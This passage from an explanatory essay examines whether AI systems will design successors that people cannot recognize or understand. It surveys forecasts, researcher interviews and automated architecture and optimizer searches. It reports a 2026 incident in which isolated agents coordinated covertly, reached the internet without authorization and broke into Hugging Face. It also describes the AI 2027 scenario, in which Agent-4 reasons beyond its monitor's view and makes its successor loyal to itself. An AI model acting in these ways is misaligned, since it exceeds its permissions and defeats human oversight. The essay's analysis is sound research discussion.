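or about 20 million researchers' worth of work, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Chollet may be right that progress takes a civilization, but one company might be able to run the equivalent of one. Whether 20 million copies of a few models would have the variety of ideas that a real research community has is another matter.

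Drexler also argued that people can know what a component is for, what information it receives and what resources it can use, even if they cannot follow its algorithm. A service that proposes new architectures might be completely opaque, but its developers could still restrict it to submitting code for others to test. Even strongly unrecognizable components could then work within a system whose overall plan people understand.

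This depends on the components staying within their limits. Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' developers knew what each one was for but could not predict from this what the group would do.

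Chollet was sceptical about the speed of progress, not the novelty of later designs. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that combines deep learning with program synthesis. In program synthesis, a system searches for short programs that explain its data.

### Forecasts of a break

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes how the design of successors might change step by step. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system to help build the next. Its third system, Agent-3, is still recognizably a language model, but it has two additions. The first is a procedure, based on an idea of Christiano's, that has a model work on problems at length and then trains its successor to produce the improved answers directly. The second lets the model pass its internal lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing out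 its reasoning in words.

This second change would let much more information pass from one step of reasoning to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. But people could no longer read the reasoning. In the scenario, Agent-4 comes to think in a form that even Agent-3, whose job is to monitor it, cannot follow.

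*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and its AI, Agent-4, studies its own circuits until it understands them, then replaces many of the untidy parts with cleaner, more logical programs. The resulting system is still partly a neural network, but the scenario describes it as going beyond the large-network paradigm of the 2020s. In the other ending, the company returns to models that reason in readable English and builds later systems from those.

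The two endings of *AI 2027* differ because people make different decisions, which illustrates the fourth premise, that the designer would choose to build the better designs. But the scenario offers little argument that a network can be turned into cleaner programs without losing its abilities. If it can, the programs might be weakly unrecognizable to today's specialists, but they could still be easier to explain than the original weights.

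In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone if its makers used "anything remotely like current techniques". They think the danger comes from training systems that nobody understands, so their argument does not require a new paradigm. The book's fictional AI, Sable, has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in numbers instead of words, and becomes more capable when it runs on more machines at once. Genewein and colleagues would probably class these features as evolutions of the current paradigm. Only the book's online supplement suggests a break from that paradigm, in a passage about an AI based on gradient descent that comes to understand intelligence better and so uses a different method to build a more comprehensible successor.

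Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered paradigm with a fairly simple core, rather than from language models. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), a pair of online essays, he cites the human cortex as evidence, because much the same tissue learns to see, speak and do mathematics. Humanity also invented language, science and technology without a body of earlier text to imitate, so Byrnes infers that some learning algorithm can do far more than today's models with far less help.

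Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results of this paradigm to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. A hundred researchers could do 30 person-years of work in less than four months. He contrasts his figure with *AI 2027*, in which he thinks closing the same gap takes millions of person-years.

The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple enough to find soon or that so little work would remain afterwards. The cortex also helps specialists recognize such an algorithm. Byrnes expects the new systems to build a model of the world and learn from rewards, which are both familiar ideas in neuroscience and AI. People might discover the paradigm themselves, in which case its first systems would not be successors as defined here. His forecast therefore includes very fast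 progress and a real break with language models, but does not require a design that people could not understand.

### What two papers of 2026 claim

Genewein and colleagues take the possibility of a new paradigm seriously but call predicting one "near impossible". They report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are insufficient for human-level AI, and list missing capabilities such as better memory and the ability to keep learning. They think developers may be able to supply these by adding components, so that the current paradigm develops smoothly into human-level AI and beyond.

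Genewein and colleagues also describe problems that could force a larger change, especially those that make training on large existing datasets a mistake. One example arises when a model learns to act from records of what an expert did, because the expert may have known things the records leave out. The model has to guess, and may then treat its guess as evidence, as if the better-informed expert had made the choice. Larger datasets of the same kind would not fix this. Genewein and colleagues observe that newer models have fewer such problems, but do not know whether that will continue.

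Another possible limit is what they call the abstraction barrier. A system trained on human writing inherits human concepts and may only be able to recombine them. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as is used today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics.

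If the barrier is real, it is a reason to doubt that language models will design unrecognizable successors. They might work much faster than people but still search only among ideas that people already have. Progress could then be fast while the designs stayed recognizable, until someone built a system that formed concepts from its own observations. But nobody has run the experiment, and physics may be an unfairly hard test. A new theory of gravity needs physical measurements, whereas a model can test an idea for a training method on a computer, at least on a small scale.

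In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues claim much less about new designs. They use the phrase "novel paradigms in AI" once, in a list of software advances that also includes more efficient training, better research management and better synthetic data, and they do not predict that successors will abandon deep learning.

The explosion that Chan and colleagues warn about is a rapid acceleration of AI progress. Their model is much like Forethought's. With average estimates from three subfields of AI research, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, or within about 17 months. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, an Axios news article, that Chan and colleagues regard such an outcome as far from certain. They also say they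 do not know how to weigh cheaper models against more capable ones when measuring software quality. Their measure, like Forethought's, counts both new principles and refinements of old ones.

Pachocki, one of their co-authors, is more specific about the first superhuman systems in *An Alien Mind*. He recalls that early results with reasoning models in 2023 persuaded him he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people, and adds that "we already see the shape of these systems". He calls such a mind alien, but he does not expect the first such systems to need an unknown kind of design.

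### How far researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gradually takes over programming and then research. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly thought it was clear how to get there, while academics more often thought getting there would require conceptual breakthroughs. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

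Some of the answers are relevant to what kind of designs to expect. A professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student imagined a huge search through training settings and other choices that engineers already make, which would produce fast progress of a familiar kind. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce "paradigm shifting ideas", partly because nobody can identify such ideas in advance. Sceptics in the group thought AI would need fundamental breakthroughs to escape local optima, which is the worry behind the third premise.

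One company researcher listed three signs that people were losing their understanding of AI. The first is that nobody can tell how a model works at all. The second is that it stops reasoning in readable text. The third is that it does things it cannot explain to people even when it tries its best, just as nobody could explain a language model to a ten-year-old. This last sign is close to strong unrecognizability, though it concerns what a system does, not necessarily its design.

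The interviewers had a follow-up question about whether automated researchers would be language models, combinations of systems or a new paradigm, but the paper does not report how many participants expected each. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and the sample was not random, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is.

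*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 CSET workshop, explains part of the disagreement by distinguishing four models of automated research.

| Model | Course of progress | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to 1,000-fold | Involvement and understanding fall towards zero |
| Fizzle | Automation increases, but each round brings too little improvement to sustain the next | Their share of the work shrinks |
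| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI cannot do limit the pace of the whole | They stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new tasks that AI cannot yet do | They remain central |

New evidence may not show which model is right until late in the process. If AI takes over another tenth of research tasks, someone who expects an explosion will see a step towards automating the rest, while someone who expects a slowdown may reply that these were the easy tasks and that AI will soon reach the hard ones.

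### Handing research over

Under the explosion model, people would soon be unable to follow the research, so they could not check each successor themselves. Some safety researchers reply that people need to understand only the first systems that take over research, because those systems can deal with the designs that follow. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a plan of this kind in *A Minimal Viable Product for Alignment* (2022). The next year OpenAI announced that it would try to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align superintelligence. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Josh Clymer suggested more generally that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI they can trust and leave the problems of much more powerful systems to it.

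The plan has three steps:

1. People study the first automated researchers closely enough to trust them.
2. These systems do safety research at least as well as people.
3. Each generation checks its successor before handing the work over.

The case for continuity supports the first step, because if the first automated researchers are language models much like today's, people can begin to study them now and may still be able to read some of their reasoning. Byrnes's forecast weakens that step, because lessons from language models might not apply to a new paradigm that reached superintelligence after 30 more person-years of work.

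Critics answer that successors would inherit any error in the first systems. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of those that follow. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, for example, Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Errors could also be unintentional. John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that early systems might produce safety research that looked convincing but was wrong, and that people would not notice. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, raises a related problem, the amount of research output people would have to supervise. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the second step because they think an AI able to align a superintelligence would be too dangerous to trust.

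Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing the right goals to the next. After 20 generations, the chance that the goals have survived is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Supporters of handover can reply that better researchers should make fewer mistakes. If the 5% risk halves with each generation, the chance of success never falls below about 90%, however long the chain becomes:

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90

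Both calculations assume that the first system had the right goals. If it did not, copying its goals more reliably makes the wrong goals last longer.

The objection is therefore stronger for goals than for technical mistakes. A successor that finds a false assumption in its predecessor's research usually has reason to correct it, because the correction helps it achieve whatever goal it has. A system with the wrong goal has no such reason to change it, as Salib observed about goals that drift.

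People could still correct an inherited error if they kept the ability to examine later systems. Toner and colleagues doubt that they would keep it, because faster research would leave less time for review and produce fewer results that people can read, and competition would discourage companies from waiting. Specialists could reuse the tools they had developed for the first systems if later designs were familiar, but those tools might fail on unrecognizable successors. People would then have to rely on a judgement they had made several generations earlier.

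## What automated search without language models has found

Researchers used machines to search for AI designs well before language models could write code. The results are early evidence about the fifth premise, that the better designs lie outside the families of designs people know.

### Searching for architectures

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. Their main task was classifying the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. For this, the controller designed convolutional networks, which apply the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every point of an image. For each layer, it chose the height and width of the filters from 1, 3, 5 and 7, the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and which earlier layers to connect. After each network was trained, its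 accuracy on unseen photographs served as the controller's reward.

With 15 layers there are 64 settings per layer and 105 possible connections between layers, which gives

64¹⁵ × 2¹⁰⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁸

designs. Every one of them is a convolutional network trained by gradient descent, so the search could not have left deep learning however long it ran.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, puts the running time at two weeks. The controller's design misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs, even after Zoph and Le had decided where to place two layers that shrink the image. They then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which lowered the error to 3.65%, their best result. The best human design of a similar type misclassified 3.74%, and another human design 3.46%.

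Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that some networks apply once per word to carry information through a text. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. The best one lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 66.0 to 62.4. Its first few steps resembled those of the LSTM, the standard human-designed cell. Some resemblance was built in, because Zoph and Le had borrowed the LSTM's memory variable when they set up the search.

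Later searches often had less freedom. Zoph, Vasudevan and Shlens (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, searched only for a small block of layers, then stacked copies of it. This reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 2.4%, and the same block achieved the best published accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out that such rules limit a search's freedom to generate arbitrary networks.

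### Random choice did almost as well

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the search methods contributed. They took the search space of DARTS, a leading method, and picked designs from it at random. In the language task, a cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier point and applies one of four functions, so there are

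8! × 4⁸ ≈ 2.6 billion

cells. In each of four trials, Li and Talwalkar compared 2,000 random cells cheaply by having them share one set of weights, and then trained the most promising cell from scratch. The best of the four reached a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS, though a repeat of the whole experiment reached only 56.5. On CIFAR-10, random search had an average error of 2.85% and DARTS 2.76%. A hand-designed version of the LSTM beat every cell the searches had found, with a perplexity of 54.4.

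Li and Talwalkar sampled about three of every million cells in the search space. If a sample that small contains a cell as good as those a leading method can find, good cells must be common in that space, and the people who defined it had already done most of the designing. This may not hold for larger spaces. In Zoph and Le's comparison, the controller clearly outperformed random search.

### Evolving the transformer

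In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le at Google ran an evolutionary search that started from the transformer. It produced the Evolved Transformer, which mixed convolutions into its layers and matched the large version of the original at translation with about 38% fewer weights. According to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), the search used 200 of Google's TPU chips and cost up to $150,000. That paper's own method cost about $1,250 a run and did slightly better in three runs out of four.

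*Primer* (2021) describes a more open search, in which an evolutionary algorithm could change the basic operations in the transformer's program. So many of the possible programs were useless that the search was feasible only when it started from copies of the transformer. Two changes produced most of the gain. One squares the output of a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a small convolution to attention, which blends each position's queries, keys and values with those of its neighbours. At 1.9 billion weights, the new model matched the transformer's performance with about a third of the training compute.

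### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps one running average of the gradient, called momentum, and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

Candidates were short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. Each received the gradient as an input, so the search did not have to discover gradients. The search started from AdamW. At each step, it picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program. The whole effort took about 3,000 TPU-days. When Chen and colleagues instead tried two million random programs on a small task, the best was much worse than AdamW.

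The program that evolution found was odd. Even without its redundant lines, it passed the gradient through an arcsine and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that had no effect on the weights. Its momentum rule took two lines, with g for the gradient and m and v for stored values:

m = 0.101g + 0.899v

new v = −0.109g + 1.109m

The second line looks strange because it subtracts the gradient. Substituting the first line into it gives

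new v ≈ 0.003g + 0.997v

which is an ordinary running average. Chen and colleagues simplified the program and called the result Lion. With w for the weights, η for the step size and λ for a constant that shrinks the weights slightly, its steps are

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Lion uses only the sign of c, so apart from the shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount at each step. It needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps only one average. It improved the accuracy of some image models by up to 2% and cut the compute needed to train others by up to a factor of five. Its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language datasets.

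*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, calls Lion compact and interpretable, but warns that rules discovered on small tasks need careful validation on large models. Chen and colleagues had this problem in about half of their runs, where the programs began early to specialize in the small tasks, and their performance on larger ones fell while their search scores kept rising.

### AutoML-Zero

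In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove as much human design as they could. Their evolutionary search assembled complete learning algorithms from 65 operations that students typically know by the end of high school, such as multiplying vectors, taking a sine or drawing a random number. They left out derivatives, so the search had to construct any gradient from other operations.

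Each algorithm has three parts. Setup runs once and fills a small memory, Predict receives an example and outputs a number, and Learn receives the right answer and may change the memory. An outer loop written by people alternates Predict and Learn on training examples, then scores Predict on new ones. Good algorithms are rare. Even when the task was to fit a linear function, and programs had a fixed length and could use only the necessary operations, about one random program in ten million beat a hand-designed one.

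The best-known result is that evolution "invented" back-propagation. In that experiment, the correct answers came from random two-layer neural networks, so the ideal predictor was a two-layer network too. Real and colleagues also fixed the number of instructions in each part and allowed only the operations that such a network and its training require. When there was just one task, evolution copied the network's weights into the program. With many tasks, each based on different weights, it found a program that could learn them. Predict calculates z = Mx, h = max(0, z) and ŷ = v·h, where M and v are the weights. Learn then makes these changes, in which ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry:

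e = η(y − ŷ)

M ← M + e(step(z) ∘ v)xᵀ

v ← v + e step(z)

Here step(z) is 1 where z is positive and 0 elsewhere. The change to M is the same as in back-propagation, but the change to v is an approximation, because gradient descent would use h instead of step(z).

The few permitted operations included a strong hint, step(z), which is the derivative of max(0, z). Even so, by a rough count, evolution could fill in the nine instructions of Learn in about 10²⁹ ways, though many of these are equivalent.

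Real and colleagues then removed most of these aids. Evolution started from empty programs and could use 58 operations in Predict and Learn. The programs had to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 or pairs of handwritten digits. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, it found an algorithm that beat a two-layer network on new pairs of classes. After tuning, the best algorithm classified 84.06% of full-size photographs correctly, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear method.

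The best algorithm adds random noise u to the input to make a = x + u and subtracts it to make b = x − u. It then outputs

o = aᵀWb

so each weight in W multiplies two input values together. It rescales every gradient to the same length, and for its final predictions it uses the sum of all the versions of W that it had during training. This is not a layered network, but each of these techniques was already known. Removing the weight sum lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by only 0.16.

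The program switches to the summed weights in a stranger way, putting them in place at the end of every Predict and taking them out at the start of every Learn. Predict and Learn alternate during training, so the sum never interferes, but Learn no longer runs during scoring, so the sum stays in place. An engineer would probably not write it this way, but could easily follow it.

Even in this freer experiment, gradient descent was easier to discover than it sounds. The outer loop converts the output o into a probability p. With the standard measure of error for such predictions, the derivative of the error with respect to o is p − y, which takes one subtraction. The derivative of aᵀWb with respect to W is abᵀ, a single operation on the list. Multiplying the two derivatives gives the gradient.

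The set-up also made some well-known alternatives to gradient descent hard to find. The memory held only eight numbers, 14 vectors and three matrices, too little to store thousands of examples and compare new ones with them. Programs had no loops or branches, so they could not easily build decision trees. This left mostly methods that make small corrections to stored weights after each example, and gradient descent is a natural way to do that. Real and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remained. For instance, the search could not find techniques that process several examples at once.

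In further experiments, evolution started from the two-layer network and adapted it to different conditions. When training had to be short, all 30 runs produced a step size that shrinks over time, which is a standard technique. Only three of 30 runs did so when training was longer. When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the step size from the average of the weight matrix. None of the two-class runs did this, and Real and colleagues do not know why it helps.

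### A learning rule stored in weights

Many human-designed rules for reinforcement learning have the agent estimate the value V of each situation s, meaning the future reward it can expect, and correct the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation, α the step size and γ a discount on later rewards. This is temporal-difference learning. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts like this one, and proposed a method that searches for both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions.

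*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a similar idea applied on a much larger scale. The learning rule is a neural network. Its input includes the agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions, and it outputs targets towards which gradient descent moves the agent's behaviour and predictions. People assigned no meaning to some of the predictions, so what they come to represent depends on the rule. To find the rule, Oh and colleagues let a population of agents learn with it in many games and adjusted the network's weights so that the agents earned more reward.

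*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the version trained on Atari video games scored 13.86 on those games, where 1 is human performance, and beat earlier hand-designed rules. It also worked in games it had not been trained on, and a version trained on a wider range of environments did better still. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

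Much of this system is familiar. The agents are neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and gradient descent also produced the rule. But the rule has no short formula like the one for temporal-difference learning. The accompanying code, Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL*, supplies it as a set of learned weights. Researchers can study how the rule behaves, and some of its unnamed predictions tend to rise before notable events such as rewards, but these observations don't come close to fully explaining how it works.

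### Applying the two tests

In the table below, the middle column tests for weak unrecognizability and the last column for strong.

| Result | Can specialists place it? | Can they understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's networks | Yes, as convolutional and recurrent networks | Yes |
| Evolved Transformer and *Primer* | Yes, as transformers | Yes |
| Lion | Yes, as an optimizer with momentum | Yes, after some algebra |
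| AutoML-Zero's best algorithm | Yes, after analysis | Yes |
| The 2025 learning rule | The agents, yes; the rule, only loosely | In part |

Only the 2025 rule comes close to being unrecognizable. A specialist who received its weights without an explanation could tell that they belonged to a neural network, but not whether the rule was a version of temporal-difference learning. It is an example of a familiar system whose weights encode the actual learning method. Nobody has shown that it is strongly unrecognizable, because someone may still find an explanation.

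### Human-drawn spaces and blind searchers

These results are weaker evidence for continuity than they seem, because people had chosen what the searches could find. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), an earlier survey, explains that the search space defines which architectures a method could discover in principle. Zoph and Le's search would have returned a convolutional network whether or not better designs exist outside its search space, so its result is not evidence for or against the fifth premise.

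AutoML-Zero is more informative because its search space included algorithms that are not neural networks. Suppose familiar techniques had an 80% chance of winning there if most better designs are strange, and a 95% chance if they are not. Someone who began with a 50% probability that most better designs are strange should lower it to about 46% after seeing familiar techniques win. These percentages are invented, but the shift must be small when the set-up favours familiar techniques so heavily.

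People also selected for readability. Chen and colleagues represented optimizers as programs partly because programs are easier to understand than neural networks, and they simplified the winning program before publishing it. They might have rejected an equally good optimizer that nobody could simplify.

Another part of the objection is that most of these search methods had no understanding of what they were changing. Evolution needs a series of intermediate designs that each survive, which is why the more open searches for transformers and optimizers started from human designs. A capable designer could reason about why a design works and go straight to a distant one, as in Chalmers's "hill-leaping". The failure of blind search to find unfamiliar designs is therefore weak evidence about what such a designer would find. Searches led by language models are a better test of this part of the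 objection.

But an unintelligent search can still produce an unfamiliar design, as the genetic algorithm behind Thompson's circuit did by exploiting physical effects in the chip. A software search has far fewer hidden effects to exploit, because an operation defined as multiplication only multiplies. The closest software parallel to Thompson's circuit is the AutoML-Zero program that exploited the scoring loop.

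The search space therefore probably explains more of the familiarity than the searcher does. People also chose to represent the 2025 rule as a neural network instead of a program, which made it so hard to read.

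## What language-model researchers have designed since 2024

Unlike most earlier search programs, a language model can read the research literature, give a reason for a change and write the code for it. Since 2024 researchers have built many systems in which language models produce the designs. The results are the newest evidence on premise 5, that the better designs lie outside the families people know. They also bear on premise 1, that AI systems come to design AI better than people do.

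### Propose, test, select

Most of these systems work in a loop. They store a collection of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model reads some of the better ones and writes a changed version, which an automatic test runs and scores. High-scoring programs become starting points for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop, as it works in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the test measuring fitness.

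The model's mutations are far better than random ones. On one of AutoML-Zero's simplest tasks, about one random program in ten million beat a hand-designed one. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a search for neural network designs in which 1,350 of 1,773 candidates beat a human design in the first round of tests. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a model that knows the field wastes fewer trials. That knowledge may also keep its designs close to what people have already tried.

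In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) divide an AI agent into a language model and a harness, meaning the tools, instructions, memory and control code around the model. They sort self-improvement methods by whether they change the model's weights or some part of the harness, and have no separate category for a new model architecture. Several of the methods borrow from deep learning by analogy. TextGrad, for example, applies the idea of back-propagation to written feedback.

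### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind reports that *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate better ideas. Its most direct contribution to AI development was speeding up a kernel, a low-level routine for a common calculation, by 23%. It did this by finding a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

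AlphaEvolve thus helped to train the kind of model it runs on, but only slightly. If the kernel took up a share p of training time, the saving was

p × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19p

For this to equal 1%, p must be about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5% of the training time.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. In Google DeepMind's 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls one of the system's circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. AlphaEvolve wrote its 2025 proposal in the standard language of chip designers, and the proposal had to pass checks that the circuit still gave the right answers. A digital circuit that passes such checks may look odd, but unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, it does not depend on unexplained effects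 in the silicon.

The system came closest to changing a training recipe when it worked on a mathematics problem. Starting from a bare outline, it designed much of a procedure that uses gradients to search for ways of multiplying matrices. Across 15 mutations, it changed the optimizer, the initial weights and the measure of error, among other things. The procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method previously known in this setting, which dates from 1969. The result was new, but the procedure that found it still used gradients.

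Google also had reasons to prefer designs that its engineers could understand. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind lists human-readable code among the rule's advantages, because engineers can interpret it, correct it and predict what it will do.

### ASI-Arch and its critics

ASI-Arch looked for better forms of linear attention. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size. In DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-Arch started from, the memory is a matrix S. When a new piece of text arrives with key k and value v, the memory predicts the value as Sk and then corrects itself:

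S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The correction is one step of gradient descent on half the squared prediction error, with β as the step size. DeltaNet therefore contains a small learner that works by the same principle used to train the whole network.

In each round, one language-model agent proposed a change and wrote the code, a second trained the new network and fixed errors, and a third analysed the results. The agents could consult about 150 notes drawn from some 100 research papers. They first trained networks of 20 million weights. About 150 of the best designs were then trained at 340 million weights, and 105 of them beat the human designs in the comparison. Xu and colleagues then trained five of them at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design.

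All five finalists add parallel paths to DeltaNet (for example, one for nearby text and one for distant text) and gates that control how much each path contributes. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas behind each design came from. It attributed 51.7% of all ideas to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thought. Among the 105 winners, the share attributed to original thought was 6.6%. The winners mostly used gates and convolutions, and rarely more exotic mechanisms such as those inspired by physics.

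The paper's first version, from July 2025, described ASI-Arch as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared its designs to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Sceptical readers replied that the system had produced many designs of similar quality and that the supposed best ones had probably scored well by chance. The current version has a plainer title and drops the claim of superintelligence.

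Luck affected the scores. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored below the original, mainly because it did 6.6 points worse on one test of yes-or-no questions. A difference of that size on one test changes the average of 14 tests by almost half a point, about half the winner's lead. But when Xu and colleagues trained new, larger versions of the five finalists, all of them beat DeltaNet, by an average of 0.56 points. Some of the design rules also improved other families of networks, and the largest gain was about two points, in a network called GLA. The improvement is therefore probably real, though small, and the order of the five means little.

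During training, the finalists also processed text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have trained on about 18 billion tokens in the time the fastest finalist took to train on 15 billion, and the extra text might have reduced the difference.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that the number of winning designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. This is weak evidence that computing power produces breakthroughs. About 6% of the experiments led to one of the 105 winners, and any search with a constant success rate would show the same pattern, even if its best design stopped improving. A later project, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture results do not settle the question, because it reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 winners and so probably describes the same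 search.

### Sixteen specialists

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a better-controlled search for linear attention designs. The search used sixteen agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received a profile of a different scientific background, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes. The agents shared their results, and a selection rule decided which agent proposed the next experiment.

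After 80 rounds, the best design was Context-First DeltaNet. Its memory has a vector c as well as a matrix S. In simplified form, it predicts the value for a key k as

c + Sk

Unlike the vector c, the matrix S contributes an amount that depends on the key. When the prediction is wrong, the network corrects c first and then uses S to fit the remaining error.

Four agents contributed to this design. One added the vector, drawing on earlier human work, and two others refined it. One revision corrected the matrix first, which made the network better at predicting text but worse at reasoning and at retrieving facts from its input. Because of this result, the fourth agent reversed the order.

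A statistician would immediately recognize the formula as a linear regression with an intercept. The order of correction is more original, but it takes only one sentence to explain.

At 1.3 billion weights, the new design did better than its human-designed starting point in every category of test. On common-sense questions, for example, it averaged 54.53%, compared with 52.65% for the starting point. Liu and colleagues gave each network the same total computation instead of the same amount of text, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

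The study also provides some evidence on premise 3, that the designer can reach the better designs from where it starts. A team without the scientific profiles stopped improving after round 22. The full team found its best design in round 68, and that design improved the search's own score about twice as much. Each result comes from a single search, so chance may explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, telling copies of one model to think like different specialists can help them escape a local optimum. The ideas that helped them still came from human disciplines, and the search could change only one part of the network, while the network's depth, width and training procedure stayed fixed.

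### Agents that rewrite their own software

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that rewrite their own code. The original Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help before making it, and the new system replaces that proof with tests of programming ability. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent examined the record of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code.

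The system kept every version that could still edit code. It favored versions with high scores and few descendants but never ruled any out, so a mediocre version could lead to a much better one later. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The new features included better editing tools and better handling of long inputs.

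Python can express any computable process, so in principle such an agent could write a new kind of AI. In this experiment, all the improvement was in the harness, because the language model's weights and the rules for keeping and choosing versions were fixed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work.

The company Weco AI reported a similar result for agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version if it scores higher on data the research agent never sees.

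Over eight days the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, which was not used in the selection. The human-built agent is Weco's own, so the comparison does not show that the system can outperform the best human engineers in general.

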